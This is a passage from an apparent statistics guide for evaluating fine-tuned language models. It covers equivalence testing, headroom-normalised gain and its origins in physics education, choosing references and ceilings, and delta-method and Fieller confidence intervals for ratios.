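The paper says that its model for clustered questions also reproduces Miller's clustered standard error for a difference between two models. This appears to be wrong for the equation as written, because the cluster effect is the same for every model and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The remaining differences are independent even within a cluster. To capture a fine-tuned model that improves more on some passages than on others, the regression also needs a random effect for each combination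 of model and cluster. A study with several training runs needs a random effect for the run as well.

These regressions can also fail on small or noisy data. In an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes, a fit estimated the cluster variance as zero even though the right-or-wrong scores were weakly clustered. With three runs per arm, a fit can easily estimate the run-noise variance as zero too. For a single base model and a single fine-tuned model, the clustered paired formula is simpler and makes fewer assumptions.

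### Showing that a gain is negligible

A non-significant gain may be too small to matter, or the study may have been too small to detect it. To show that a gain is negligible, the team must decide in advance which changes count as negligible, say those under 2 points either way (the equivalence margin), and then check whether the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one against a gain of 2 points or more and the other against a loss of 2 points or more.

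The margin should be the smallest gain that would change a decision. Choosing it after seeing the result makes the test worthless, because one can always pick a margin wide enough to pass.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With 200 questions and eight answers each, the 90% interval extends 3.3 points either side of the estimate, so the invented study could not have shown equivalence within 2 points even if it had observed a gain of zero. To have an 80% chance of showing this when the true gain is zero, it would need about 1,700 questions with eight answers each, or about 5,100 with one answer each. Even if two models agree on every question in a pool of 20, the Bonett–Price 95% interval runs from −12.6 to 12.6 points.

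A gain can be statistically significant but still negligible. For example, an interval from 0.3 to 1.3 points excludes zero but lies well inside the margin. Sometimes only one side of the margin matters. A team checking whether training on mathematics has damaged a model's writing needs to show only that the lower limit of the 90% interval for the change in the writing score is above −2.

Kaplan uses equivalence tests on fine-tuned models and, where no change is detectable, states how large a change the data do not rule out. Any study that reports "no effect" can do the same by including the interval.

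### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 2.1 to 9.9 covers noise from questions and sampled answers, for one fine-tuned model under one evaluation protocol. Bias moves the whole interval without widening it. If the lenient parser from the earlier example is the fair one, the gain is 3 points and the interval is roughly −0.9 to 6.9. Chandrahas similarly warns that the evalci library computes correctly from the scores it receives but can't correct for differences in how people produced them.

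Other omissions, such as variation from the choice of judge and prompt, make the interval too narrow. Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the invented study's standard error were 50% too small, the corrected interval would be −1.8 to 13.8. The problem is probably smaller with a fixed checker and a single agreed prompt.

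An interval from a single run also omits run noise. Wang suggests that teams with several runs of one recipe test every pair of runs against each other with the ordinary paired test. If the seed added nothing beyond question and answer noise, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly. A higher share means that the interval from a single run is too narrow for a claim about the recipe. In Wang's data, the share was above 5% on one question-answering test and below 5% on HellaSwag.

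## Express the gain as a share of the remaining headroom

In the invented study, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.60 to 0.66. Another model that goes from 0.90 to 0.93 gains only half as many points, but it had much less room to improve. Many papers adjust for this by dividing the gain by the headroom, which is the distance from the reference score to the ceiling:

headroom-normalised gain = (after − before) / (ceiling − before)

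With a ceiling of 1, the first model gained 0.06/0.40 = 0.15 of its headroom and the second gained 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. The second model therefore gained a larger share of its headroom, although its gain in points was half as large.

When the ceiling is 1, the headroom is simply the error rate, so the share equals the relative reduction in errors:

(F − B)/(1 − B) = 1 − (1 − F)/(1 − B)

where F and B are the fine-tuned and base scores. The base model in the invented study made 80 errors and the fine-tuned model 68, which is 15% fewer. The shares of successive training stages don't add up, because each stage works on the errors that the previous one left. If one stage removes 15% of the errors and the next removes 30% of the rest, 0.85 × 0.70 = 59.5% remain, for a total share of 40.5%.

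Adding easy questions to the pool does not change the share. Suppose the team adds 200 questions that both models always answer correctly. The scores become 0.80 and 0.83, so the gain halves to 3 points, but the share is still 0.03/0.20 = 0.15. If the team instead adds 200 questions that no model can answer, the scores become 0.30 and 0.33, and the share falls to 0.04. It returns to 0.15 only if the team measures headroom up to 0.5, the highest possible score on this pool, instead of up to 1.

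### From teaching films to language models

The formula comes from education research. According to *Course assessment using multi-stage pre/post testing and the components of normalized change* (Dellwo, 2010), Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield used it in 1949 to measure what people learned from instructional films, and called it the "effectiveness index". Frank Gery proposed it again in 1972 as a "gap-closing" measure. It became standard in physics teaching after Hake named it the normalised gain in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998).

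Hake collected results from tests given before and after 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students in total. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score on average. The 48 courses in which students worked on problems and got immediate feedback closed 48%. Hake asked instructors to send in their data and acknowledged that this favoured outstanding courses.

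There are two ways to average the measure. Hake divided the class's average gain by its average headroom, while many others compute a share for each student and average the shares. For one class of 105 students, *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (Bao, 2006) gives 0.435 by the first method and 0.364 by the second. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), a guide for physics teachers, reports that most published studies don't state which method they used.

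When each question has one right-or-wrong answer, you cannot compute a share for each question, because the base model has no headroom on the 120 questions it already answers correctly. Across tasks, you can either average the tasks' shares or divide the total gain by the total headroom, but the two methods can give different results. If the two models above were one model on two tasks of equal size, the first method would give 0.225 and the second 9/50 = 0.18. The second method gives more weight to tasks with more headroom.

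In 2023, Burns and colleagues used the same formula in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They fine-tuned a strong model on labels written by a weak model, which stood in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

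If the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72, and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The baseline is the supervisor's score rather than the strong model's own score before training. Part of the PGR may therefore be ability that the strong model had before it saw any labels, so it is not a fine-tuning gain in the usual sense.

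### Which reference to subtract

Continual Learning Bench uses the formula with two different references. The systems in it improve by keeping a record of earlier problems, without any change to the model's parameters. For its normalised gain, Asawa and colleagues subtract the score of the same system without that record. For its normalised reward, they always subtract the score of one fixed model, GPT-5.4, working without a record. Both versions divide by the distance from the chosen reference to the task's ceiling, and average over the six tasks. Some of their results, in per cent, are:

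| System | Normalised gain (own reference) | Normalised reward (fixed reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 6.2 | −5.6 |

Comparing a system with its own reference measures how much it learned, while comparing it with the fixed reference measures how well it performed in the end. Gemini improved with experience but still did worse than GPT-5.4 did without any experience. Of the two notepad systems, Sonnet has the larger gain, by well more than the margins of error, while GPT-5.4 has the higher reward, by an amount within them. GPT-5.4 with its full history has the same value in both columns because its own reference is also the fixed one.

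For the same final score, a lower reference score raises the share. A model that ends at 0.66 has a share of 0.15 if it started at 0.60 and 0.32 if it started at 0.50. An evaluation that underrates the base model, for example because the parser misses its answers, therefore inflates both the gain and the share. Asawa and colleagues describe something similar in their database task, where much of the best system's gain arose because its score without a record often collapsed to zero.

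The fixed reference avoids this problem, and a system's score doesn't change when others join the leaderboard. But a positive score is no longer evidence of learning. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a mixture of the benchmark's tasks and customer-service conversations. Claude Opus 5 had a normalised reward of 0.178 without memory and 0.169 with a full history of earlier problems. Someone who saw only the second number might conclude that the model had learned from experience.

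The model's starting score is the right reference for judging a training recipe in a fine-tuning study. A fixed reference is more useful for choosing which finished model to deploy, although raw scores would give the same ranking on a single question pool.

### Three ideas of equal improvement

A third way to compare gains uses the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p). The change in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds after training minus that of the odds before. Each of the three measures puts a different improvement first:

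| Change in score | Raw gain in points | Headroom share | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 to 0.66 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 to 0.93 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Each measure assumes something about how learning works. Bao (2007), in *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement*, makes the assumptions explicit with equations for a student's score s over a course of instruction. In one model, teaching hits topics at random and helps only when it hits something the student gets wrong. The rate of learning is then proportional to what is still wrong:

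ds/dt = α(1 − s), so the headroom share after time t is 1 − e^(−αt)

The share depends on the teaching and not on the starting score, which is exactly what one would want from a measure of teaching. In another model, students use what they already know to correct what they don't, so learning requires both:

ds/dt = γs(1 − s), so the log-odds rise by γt

The score then follows an S-shaped curve, and the change in log-odds is the same for every starting score. If the raw gain were constant, the rate of learning wouldn't depend on s, which cannot stay true near the ceiling. *Mathematical learning models that depend on prior knowledge and instructional strategies* (Pritchard, Lee and Bao, 2008) derives further curves from different theories of learning.

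The choice matters when someone uses a gain to predict what a recipe would do for another model. Suppose a recipe takes one model from 0.60 to 0.66. Its predicted effect on other models is:

| Starting score | Same raw gain | Same headroom share | Same change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The headroom share and the log-odds give almost the same prediction near the top of the scale but very different ones near the bottom. For reinforcement learning, the log-odds prediction seems more plausible near the bottom, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions on which every answer fails. A constant headroom share is more plausible for supervised fine-tuning, because demonstrations can teach a model to answer questions it never gets right on its own.

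Only data can show whether a measure is independent of the starting score. In Hake's data, a course's average headroom share had a correlation of only +0.02 with its average starting score, compared with −0.49 for the raw gain. This was the main argument for the measure, but later evidence is less favourable. *Beyond normalized gain* (Christman, Miller and Stewart, 2024) cites a study that found a correlation of 0.33, and in its own data from 4,409 students, better-prepared classes also had larger shares. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the scores instead (Cohen's d) did not remove the pattern. The paper recommends plotting the final score against the starting score and reporting the whole curve.

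Sagtani and Garg's results allow a rough version of Hake's check on a language model. Their hard pool contains 16 types of problem, on which the base model scores from 0.11 to 0.64. Across these types, the raw gain from demonstrations correlates at −0.74 with the base score, and the headroom share at +0.41. With 16 types, a correlation of +0.41 could easily arise by chance. The headroom share is therefore closer than the raw gain to being independent of the base score, at least for this model and this training. The log-odds can't be compared in the same way because the fine-tuned model scored 1.000 on three of the types, where the log-odds are infinite.

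### When the score falls

If a model drops from 0.95 to 0.90, its headroom-normalised gain is −0.05/0.05 = −1.0, which reflects a doubling of its errors. The same 5-point loss from 0.60 would be only −0.125, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 would be −9. Gains cannot exceed 1 if scores stay at or below the ceiling, but losses have no such limit, so one bad result near the ceiling can dominate an average. For example, a model that scores 0.30 on this metric for each of three tasks and −1.0 for a fourth has an average slightly below zero.

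Marx and Cummings proposed an alternative for education, the normalised change, which divides a gain by the largest possible gain and a loss by the largest possible loss. Following Bao's version of the formula:

- if the score rises, (after − before)/(1 − before)
- if the score falls, (after − before)/before

The fall from 0.95 to 0.90 becomes −0.05/0.95, or about −0.05, and every value lies between −1 and 1.

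Normalised change puts gains and losses on different scales. Starting from 0.95, a rise of 2 points counts as +0.40 and a fall of 2 points as −0.02. If a useless recipe raised one task by 2 points from that score and lowered another by 2 points, its average would be +0.19. McKagan and colleagues report that Marx and Cummings saw the greater weight on gains as an advantage when averaging over students. For comparing training recipes, it is a serious defect because it rewards changes that only shift points from one task to another. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) adds that the normalised change still depends on how the starting scores are distributed. In a fine-tuning study, it is safer to report a loss in points or as an increase in errors.

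Even a positive share can hide losses. Dellwo splits it into the proportion of earlier mistakes that were corrected, G, and the proportion of earlier right answers that were lost, L:

share = G − L × before/(1 − before)

In the invented study, G is 30/80 = 0.375 and L is 18/120 = 0.15. The factor before/(1 − before) is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so the share is 0.375 − 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.15. A model that kept all 120 right answers and added 12 would have the same share, with G = 0.15 and L = 0. Under Dellwo's rule, one course is better than another only if it corrects more mistakes and has the smaller loss term, so neither of these models is better than the other.

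With one answer per question, however, both G and L include a lot of answer noise. In the invented study, each model's two answers disagreed on 36 of the 200 questions. If the base model answered every question again, it would lose about 18 right answers and gain about 18 others, so the 18 losses after fine-tuning may all be noise. Physics teachers face the same problem, and McKagan and colleagues cite researchers who could not tell whether students had lost knowledge or had guessed correctly the first time.

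### Which ceiling to use

A ceiling of 1 is the usual choice, but other ceilings can be more informative. For the invented study, with made-up values, the share would be:

| Ceiling | Value | Share | What a share of 1 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 1.00 | 0.15 | every answer is right |
| Limit set by errors in the answer key | 0.97 | 0.16 | the model is as good as the key can show |
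| Best known result on the pool | 0.90 | 0.20 | the model matches the record |
| Score of a stronger model | 0.80 | 0.30 | the model matches the stronger one |

Using the maximum score as the ceiling keeps shares from different years comparable because it never changes, but it may be unattainable. The best known result is attainable, but a new record raises the ceiling and so lowers every share calculated earlier. A stronger model's score is a natural ceiling when a smaller model is trained to imitate the stronger one, though the share will exceed 1 if the fine-tuned model outperforms its teacher.

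If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 0.97, and a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the key's errors. Using 0.97 instead of 1 as the ceiling hardly changes the share for a model that starts at 0.60, but it raises the share from 0.30 to 0.43 for the model that went from 0.90 to 0.93. With a ceiling of 0.95, that model's share would be 0.60. An error in the estimated ceiling therefore changes the share more when the model starts closer to the ceiling.

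An imperfect grader also lowers the ceiling. The grader in the earlier example accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, so the measured scores are 0.610 and 0.661, and a perfect model would score 0.95. Using a ceiling of 1 gives a share of 0.051/0.390 = 0.13, which is too low. Replacing it with 0.95 gives 0.051/0.340 = 0.15, the true value. The correction works because the grader's errors shrink the gain and the headroom by the same factor, which cancels. This is true only if the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers.

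Tasks on one benchmark can have different kinds of ceiling. In Continual Learning Bench, four of the six ceilings are 1.0. To score 1.0 in the database task, a system would have to answer all 40 questions without any exploratory queries, although it starts without knowing how the database is organised. The poker ceiling is 9.49 big blinds per hand, from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards. For the disease task, Asawa and colleagues estimated the ceiling from predictions based on the true survival model. Gaining 0.2 of the headroom is therefore a different achievement in each task, but averaging the shares across tasks counts these achievements as equal.

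Sometimes nobody can measure the relevant ceiling. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested programs that automatically improve a model's prompt without changing its parameters. They define the practical ceiling as the best score that any prompt could achieve with the model, sampling settings and scoring fixed. They call it "generally unobservable", because nobody can try every prompt. Finding a better prompt shows only that the ceiling is at least as high as that prompt's score.

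Their results still put limits on the share. On 250 problems from MATH-500, the program GEPA raised the exact-match score of Qwen3.8-27B from 0.828 to 0.904. If the highest achievable score were 1, GEPA would have gained 0.076/0.172 = 44% of the headroom. If no prompt could do better than GEPA's, it would have gained 100%. Leaving noise aside, the true share is between these two figures. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, neither of the two programs they tested improved on a one-line prompt with either model. There may have been no headroom, or the programs may have failed to find a better prompt. Giummarra and colleagues treat three things as signs of little headroom: a strong starting score, hand-written prompts that don't help, and validation gains that disappear on new questions, but none of these is proof.

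No experiment can show the best score that any fine-tuning could produce, so a headroom share always depends on the ceiling someone chose. A paper that reports the share should state that ceiling and the scores before and after fine-tuning, so that readers can recalculate the share with a different ceiling.

### What reinforcement learning added after demonstrations

The choice of reference matters most when a model goes through several training stages. In their study of faulty AI training jobs, Sagtani and Garg measured how much GRPO adds after training on demonstrations. Their benchmark has 1,877 synthetic problems, and the model has to name each fault and supply corrected settings.

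Besides the 200 hard problems, they evaluated on 241 problems with new wordings and variants and on an ordinary test pool of 236 problems. A short pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already used the hard and test pools. One pass through the demonstrations raised the score on the hard pool from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO left it at 0.314. They had planned to compare the two methods, but they changed the question after the pilot and wrote down the new hypotheses, tests and wording of the conclusions before the main run.

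The main run had four arms: the base model, SFT with two passes through the demonstrations, the same SFT followed by 60 steps of GRPO, and 60 steps of GRPO from the base model. The last arm was there to check whether GRPO had failed in the pilot only because the training was so short. The mean rewards on all three pools were:

| Pool | Base | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
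| Hard (200) | 0.309 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.325 |
| New variants (241) | 0.340 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.370 |
| Test (236) | 0.338 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.361 |

The base model had 69.1 points of headroom on the hard pool, and training on demonstrations gained 51.9 of them, or 75%. On the new variants, it gained 51.5 of 66.0 points, or 78%. This left GRPO 17.2 points of headroom on the hard pool and 14.5 on the new variants.

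The planned tests covered the problems with interacting faults or computed quantities, where Sagtani and Garg expected GRPO to help most. On 180 such problems in the hard pool, GRPO added 0.22 points to the SFT model's score, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On 168 such problems among the new variants, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. They describe the first result as no detectable gain and the second as "modest but measurable", following wording fixed in advance.

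Sagtani and Garg put these gains at about 1 to 2% of the remaining headroom. The two gains come from subsets and the headroom from the full pools, but this makes little difference. Based on their scores by problem type, the remaining headroom on the 180 hard problems is 18.4 points, so the gain there is 1.2% of the headroom.

The same training looks very different depending on the reference:

| Comparison | Hard pool | New variants |
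|---|---|---|
| SFT, then GRPO, measured from the base model | 52.1 points, 75% | 51.8 points, 78% |
| GRPO alone, measured from the base model | 1.6 points, 2% | 3.0 points, 5% |
| SFT, then GRPO, measured from the SFT model | 0.2 points, 1% | 0.3 points, 2% |

The demonstrations account for nearly all of the 75% in the first row.

Dividing by headroom also changes the comparison in the last two rows. GRPO gained eight to ten times as many points from the base model as it did after SFT, but only about twice as much as a share of headroom. The gains after SFT are so uncertain that the ratio could be almost anything, so this is weak evidence that GRPO worked about half as well after SFT and had less left to improve. The study also has no arm that trained with GRPO before demonstrations, so it can't show how the credit would be divided in that order.

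A ceiling of 1 is unusually well justified here because the program that grades the answers also computes the correct ones. But GRPO may have been unable to reach it because, as described earlier, the SFT model's answers often tied. Sagtani and Garg suggest that problems meant for reinforcement learning should leave a different kind of headroom, in which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With 17 points of that kind of headroom, a much larger gain might be possible.

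The gain of 0.33 points is also uncertain for other reasons. Its interval barely excludes zero, and it was one of two main tests. The interval also leaves out noise between runs, which was about 0.3 points for even the steadiest recipes described earlier, so another seed could plausibly remove the gain or double it.

Sagtani and Garg also note as limits that they tested one small model, one algorithm and 60 training steps, all on synthetic problems from a single generator. The new variants change the wording and details of the problems but don't come from a different field. The demonstrations were perfect answers from the same generator, which gave SFT an advantage it would lack where demonstrations are scarce or contain errors. With weaker demonstrations, SFT would probably have left more headroom, and GRPO might have achieved a larger share of it.

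## Put an interval on a headroom-normalised gain and check it for bias

The fine-tuned model in the invented study gained 0.15 of its headroom. The base score of 0.60 is an estimate, and the formula for this share uses it twice, in the gain (F − B) and in the headroom (1 − B). If the base model happened to score a point too low, at 0.59, the gain and the headroom would both be a point too large, and the share would be 7/41 = 0.17. The two errors partly offset each other, because a larger gain raises the share and a larger headroom lowers it. An interval for the share has to allow for the base score's error in both places.

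### The delta method

Write D for the gain, H for the headroom and g = D/H for the share. If D is off by a small amount e_D and H by a small amount e_H, the share is off by about

(e_D − g · e_H) / H

Taking the variance of this expression gives the delta-method standard error:

SE(g) = √( Var(D) + g² · Var(H) − 2g · Cov(D, H) ) / H

The covariance Cov(D, H) measures how much the errors in the gain and the headroom vary together. It is usually positive because both subtract the same B. In the invented study, Var(D) is 11.8, Var(H) is 12.0 and the covariance is 6.3, all in squared points. The sum under the root is 11.8 + 0.3 − 1.9 = 10.2, and its square root is 3.2 points. Dividing by the 40 points of headroom gives a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.31.

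The same result comes more easily from the individual questions. For each one, compute

zᵢ = (gain on the question) − g × (headroom on the question)

where the headroom is 1 if the base model was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then SE(g) = √(Σzᵢ²)/(n · H). This table applies the formula to the invented study and to a nearly saturated pool, also of 200 questions, on which the base model scores 0.95 and the fine-tuned model 0.96:

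| | z | Invented study | Nearly saturated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 102 | 186 |
| Only the fine-tuned model right | 1 − g | 30 | 6 |
| Only the base model right | −1 | 18 | 4 |
| Neither right | −g | 50 | 4 |
| Share g | | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Σz² | | 40.8 | 8.0 |
| Standard error of the share | | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The share is larger in the second pool, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of the training. The models disagree on only ten questions, so the gain in points is less noisy than in the first pool, but dividing by a headroom of 0.05 multiplies the noise by 20. The interval for the share runs from −0.35 to 0.75. With the same proportions of answers, reducing the standard error to 0.08 would take 2,500 questions.

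If questions come in clusters, the z values should be summed within each cluster before squaring. If the ceiling is another model's measured score, as in the performance gap recovered, the headroom on a question is that model's reward minus the base model's. The formula then also includes the noise in the ceiling.

A common shortcut is to compute an interval for the gain and divide both limits by the headroom, as if the headroom were known exactly. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for ratios, calls this the zero-variance method and warns that it often makes intervals too narrow. For a headroom share, it can make them too narrow or too wide. In the invented study, the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.086, which is slightly too large because it ignores how errors in the gain and the headroom partly offset each other. If the two models swapped places and the score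 fell from 0.66 to 0.60, the shortcut would give 0.10, while the delta method would give 0.11. The shortcut is fine for very small shares. For example, the 1.2% share that Sagtani and Garg's GRPO stage gained after demonstrations has an interval from about −0.3% to 2.8%, which noise in the headroom hardly affects.

Researchers in other fields have been slow to put intervals on ratios. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, surveyed 122 papers on programming languages and computer systems. Of the 65 that reported a ratio of running times, only three gave its uncertainty, and two of those seem to have used the zero-variance shortcut.

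### When the headroom is uncertain too

The delta method treats the share as a linear function of the two scores. This approximation is poor near the ceiling, where a small decrease in headroom changes the share much more than an equal increase does.

Fieller's method, from 1940, avoids dividing by the headroom. It goes through possible values of the true share. If the true share were ρ, then D − ρH would be zero on average, so the method

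1. computes D − ρH from the data;
2. computes its standard error, √(Var(D) − 2ρ · Cov(D, H) + ρ² · Var(H));
3. keeps ρ in the interval if D − ρH is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

On the nearly saturated pool, ρ = −0.5 would mean that training had increased the errors by half. For this value, D − ρH is 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035, with a standard error of 0.021. That is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so this interval includes −0.5, although the delta interval excluded it. The two limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation, so there is no need to try values one by one.

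The joint bootstrap reaches a similar answer by resampling whole questions, as described earlier, and recomputing the ratio each time.

| Method | Invented study | Nearly saturated pool |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | −0.01 to 0.31 | −0.35 to 0.75 |
| Fieller | −0.02 to 0.30 | −0.78 to 0.69 |
| Joint bootstrap | −0.02 to 0.30 | −0.67 to 0.67 |

The choice of method makes almost no difference when there are 40 points of headroom, but at 5 points the delta method badly understates how poor the result might be.

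Suppose the base model makes three errors on 200 questions and the fine-tuned model makes two, with the base model alone right on one question and the fine-tuned model alone right on two. The share is 0.33. For very large negative values of ρ, the test in step 3 comes down to how many standard errors the headroom is from zero. The headroom is 0.015 and its standard error is 0.0086, a ratio of 1.7. Because this is below 1.96, Fieller's method cannot rule out even extreme negative shares, and for this pool it rules out no value of the share at all. In other cases with a ratio below 1.96, it excludes only a range in the middle and keeps all values above and below that range.

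An interval that contains every number is the correct result when the headroom might be practically zero, because the ratio might then be almost anything. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang showing that any method which always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far below its stated coverage. In one published example that Franz recalculated, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero, so the upper limit was 498 by Fieller's method and below 10 by every other method.

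The ordinary bootstrap has the same weakness. On the pool with three errors, about 5% of resamples contain none of them, so their headroom is zero and the ratio is undefined. A program that silently drops those resamples will print a finite interval. Franz recommends a variant by Hwang that bootstraps the test statistic from step 3 and then solves Fieller's equation, so it can still give an unbounded interval. It also works better on skewed data.

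In Franz's simulations with 20 and 500 pairs of measurements, Fieller's method covered the true ratio close to 95% of the time throughout. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap did about as well when the denominator was at least three times its standard error. For a pool of 200 right-or-wrong questions, the base model must make at least nine errors to meet that condition. It makes ten on the nearly saturated pool, which is just enough, but the lower limits from the delta and Fieller methods still differ widely there. Fieller's method is the safer default, and it requires only the same three variances.

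### Reporting a ratio only when the denominator is clearly above zero

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) studies how fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. It reports a ratio only if the confidence interval of the denominator excludes zero. Fieller's interval for the ratio is finite under exactly the same condition, if both intervals use the same variances and multiplier.

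The rule prevents the worst results, such as a share of 0.33 based on three errors, but a finite interval may still be too wide to be useful. The nearly saturated pool satisfies the rule because its headroom of 5 points has a normal interval from 2 to 8, yet the interval for its share runs from a large loss to a large gain.

The rule's strictness depends on the type of interval. With the normal interval, a base model needs at least four errors on 200 questions to pass. The Wilson interval excludes zero after a single error, which is reasonable because a model that has made one error certainly has some headroom below a ceiling of 1. But a team applying the rule with Wilson intervals would publish shares based on one wrong answer. Franz's threshold of three standard errors is a better filter for right-or-wrong rewards.

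The rule also discards results selectively. Fieller's 95% coverage counts the unbounded intervals, which always contain the true value. If a team publishes only the bounded intervals, the coverage of those intervals can be arbitrarily low, as Franz notes.

The rule also biases the point estimates. Suppose both models fail each question 2% of the time at random, so the true share is zero. On 200 questions, the base model makes four errors on average, and with a normal interval about 57% of such comparisons pass the rule. These tend to be the ones in which the base model made more errors by chance, so the published shares average about +0.21. Dropping the rule would not remove the bias, because the average over all comparisons in which the base model made at least one error is about −0.31. Across several tasks, the rule also excludes those on which the base model was already strong, so the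 results describe the recipe only on tasks with plenty of room for improvement.

None of this affects the raw gain. On the pool with three errors, the gain is 0.5 points with a Bonett–Price interval from −1.7 to 2.7, so training probably changed accuracy by less than 3 points. That result is fairly precise and still worth reporting, even though the ratio failed the rule.

### When the base score is wrong

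The intervals so far account only for noise, but the base score may also be biased. The table holds the fine-tuned score fixed and varies only the team's estimate of the base score.

| Fine-tuned score | Base score as read | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.33 |

An error of 2 points in either direction changes the first share by about 0.04, but near the ceiling the same error can double the share or turn it into a substantial loss. Errors of this size are common. In the invented study, answer noise alone has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the strict parser from the earlier example lowered the base score by 3 points. With the lenient parser, the base score is 0.63 and the share is 0.08, about half the original figure.

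The first three rows also show how noise can create a false pattern. If these were three models whose true scores were all 0.60 before training and 0.66 after, the one with the lowest measured starting score would appear to have gained the largest share of its headroom, although the models are identical. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, find that measurement error creates a negative link between students' starting scores and their normalised gains, even if the two are really unrelated.

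Noise alone can produce a strong negative correlation between the measured base score and the share. If many identical models each had their own base and final evaluation, with equal and independent noise in both scores, the correlation would be about −0.65 for the share and −0.71 for the raw gain. It is weaker when the models' true starting scores differ a lot, because noise then accounts for less of the variation. But someone who compares a handful of similar models and concludes that weaker ones benefit more from a recipe may be seeing only noise.

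### The dispute over strong starters

Physics teachers have argued mostly about a bias in the opposite direction. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, collected test results from 4,551 students in 89 courses. A course's average starting score correlated at +0.43 with its normalised gain but only −0.11 with Cohen's d, the gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start with high scores.

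They then examined whether the choice of measure could change a practical conclusion by comparing men and women in 43 courses. The men had started with the higher average in 41 of them. Men benefited more from the teaching in 33 courses by normalised gain, but in only 22, about half, by Cohen's d. A researcher who used normalised gain would probably report that the courses widened the gap between men and women, while one who used Cohen's d would not.

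Coletta and Steinert replied in 2020 that the charge rests on omitted variable bias, which occurs when an analysis leaves out something that affects both quantities it compares. Students with stronger reasoning skills tend to know more physics at the start, and they also learn more from the same course, so starting scores correlate with gains even if the measure is fair. Coletta and Steinert give five examples, including one that Nissen and colleagues had cited, in which they find no bias in the measure after careful analysis. They still advise teachers to report a measure of ability, such as scores on a reasoning test or the SAT, beside the normalised gain, because ability may affect the gain more than the teaching does.

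The correlation of +0.43 does not prove bias, since nobody knows how much the students in each course really learned. Cohen's d, which Nissen and colleagues treat as the neutral standard, also depends on the starting score. In their data, courses with higher starting averages had more widely spread scores (a correlation of 0.67), and dividing by a larger spread lowers d for those courses. The raw gain had a correlation of only +0.11 with the starting score, so students gained roughly the same number of points wherever they started. Courses that started higher had less headroom, and dividing similar gains by less headroom gives a larger normalised gain.

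Measurement error lowers the correlation, so it cannot explain the positive value of 0.43, which would if anything be higher without it. However, McKagan and colleagues mention a later meta-analysis by Von Korff and colleagues that found no correlation in the published literature. In the data of Christman and colleagues, neither normalised gain nor Cohen's d removed the effect of students' preparation. This supports Coletta and Steinert's advice to report ability, but also Nissen and colleagues' doubts about comparing different groups.

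The same ambiguity arises in fine-tuning. If a recipe closes a larger share of the headroom for a 30-billion-parameter model than for a 3-billion-parameter one that started lower, the metric may favour models with higher starting scores, or the larger model may learn better. Running the recipe on several models of the same size with different starting scores would help distinguish these explanations.

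Replacing the formula does not necessarily help. In *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach*, a June 2026 medical-education study, Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues object that normalised gain may inflate the results of high starters and works poorly near the maximum score. Their alternative multiplies the gain in percentage points by the starting score and divides by a constant, usually 50. In a data set of 170 students, its results correlated at 0.93 with those of a standard psychometric model. But the formula favours high starters by design, since a student who starts from zero gets no credit, whatever the final score. Like normalised gain, it also uses the starting score twice.

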